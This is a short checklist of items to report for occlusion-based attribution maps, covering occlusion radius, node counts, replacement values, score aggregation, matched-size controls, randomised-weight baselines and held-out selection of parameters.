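- The radius, and the smallest, median and largest number of occluded nodes. For a surface, add the area in square millimetres.
- The replacement values, the number of nodes in the scored region, and whether the score is a total, an average or a maximum.
- The rank correlation between score and node count at each radius, with centres grouped by their distance from the scored region.
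- The number, shape and position of the matched-size controls, and the share of them that each highlighted centre exceeds.
- The rank correlation between maps at neighbouring radii, next to the value expected from overlap alone.
- Maps from several networks with randomised weights.
- Which participants or inputs served to choose the radius and the highlighted centres, and which served to test them.
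- The uncorrected map beside any corrected one, with the formula for the correction.
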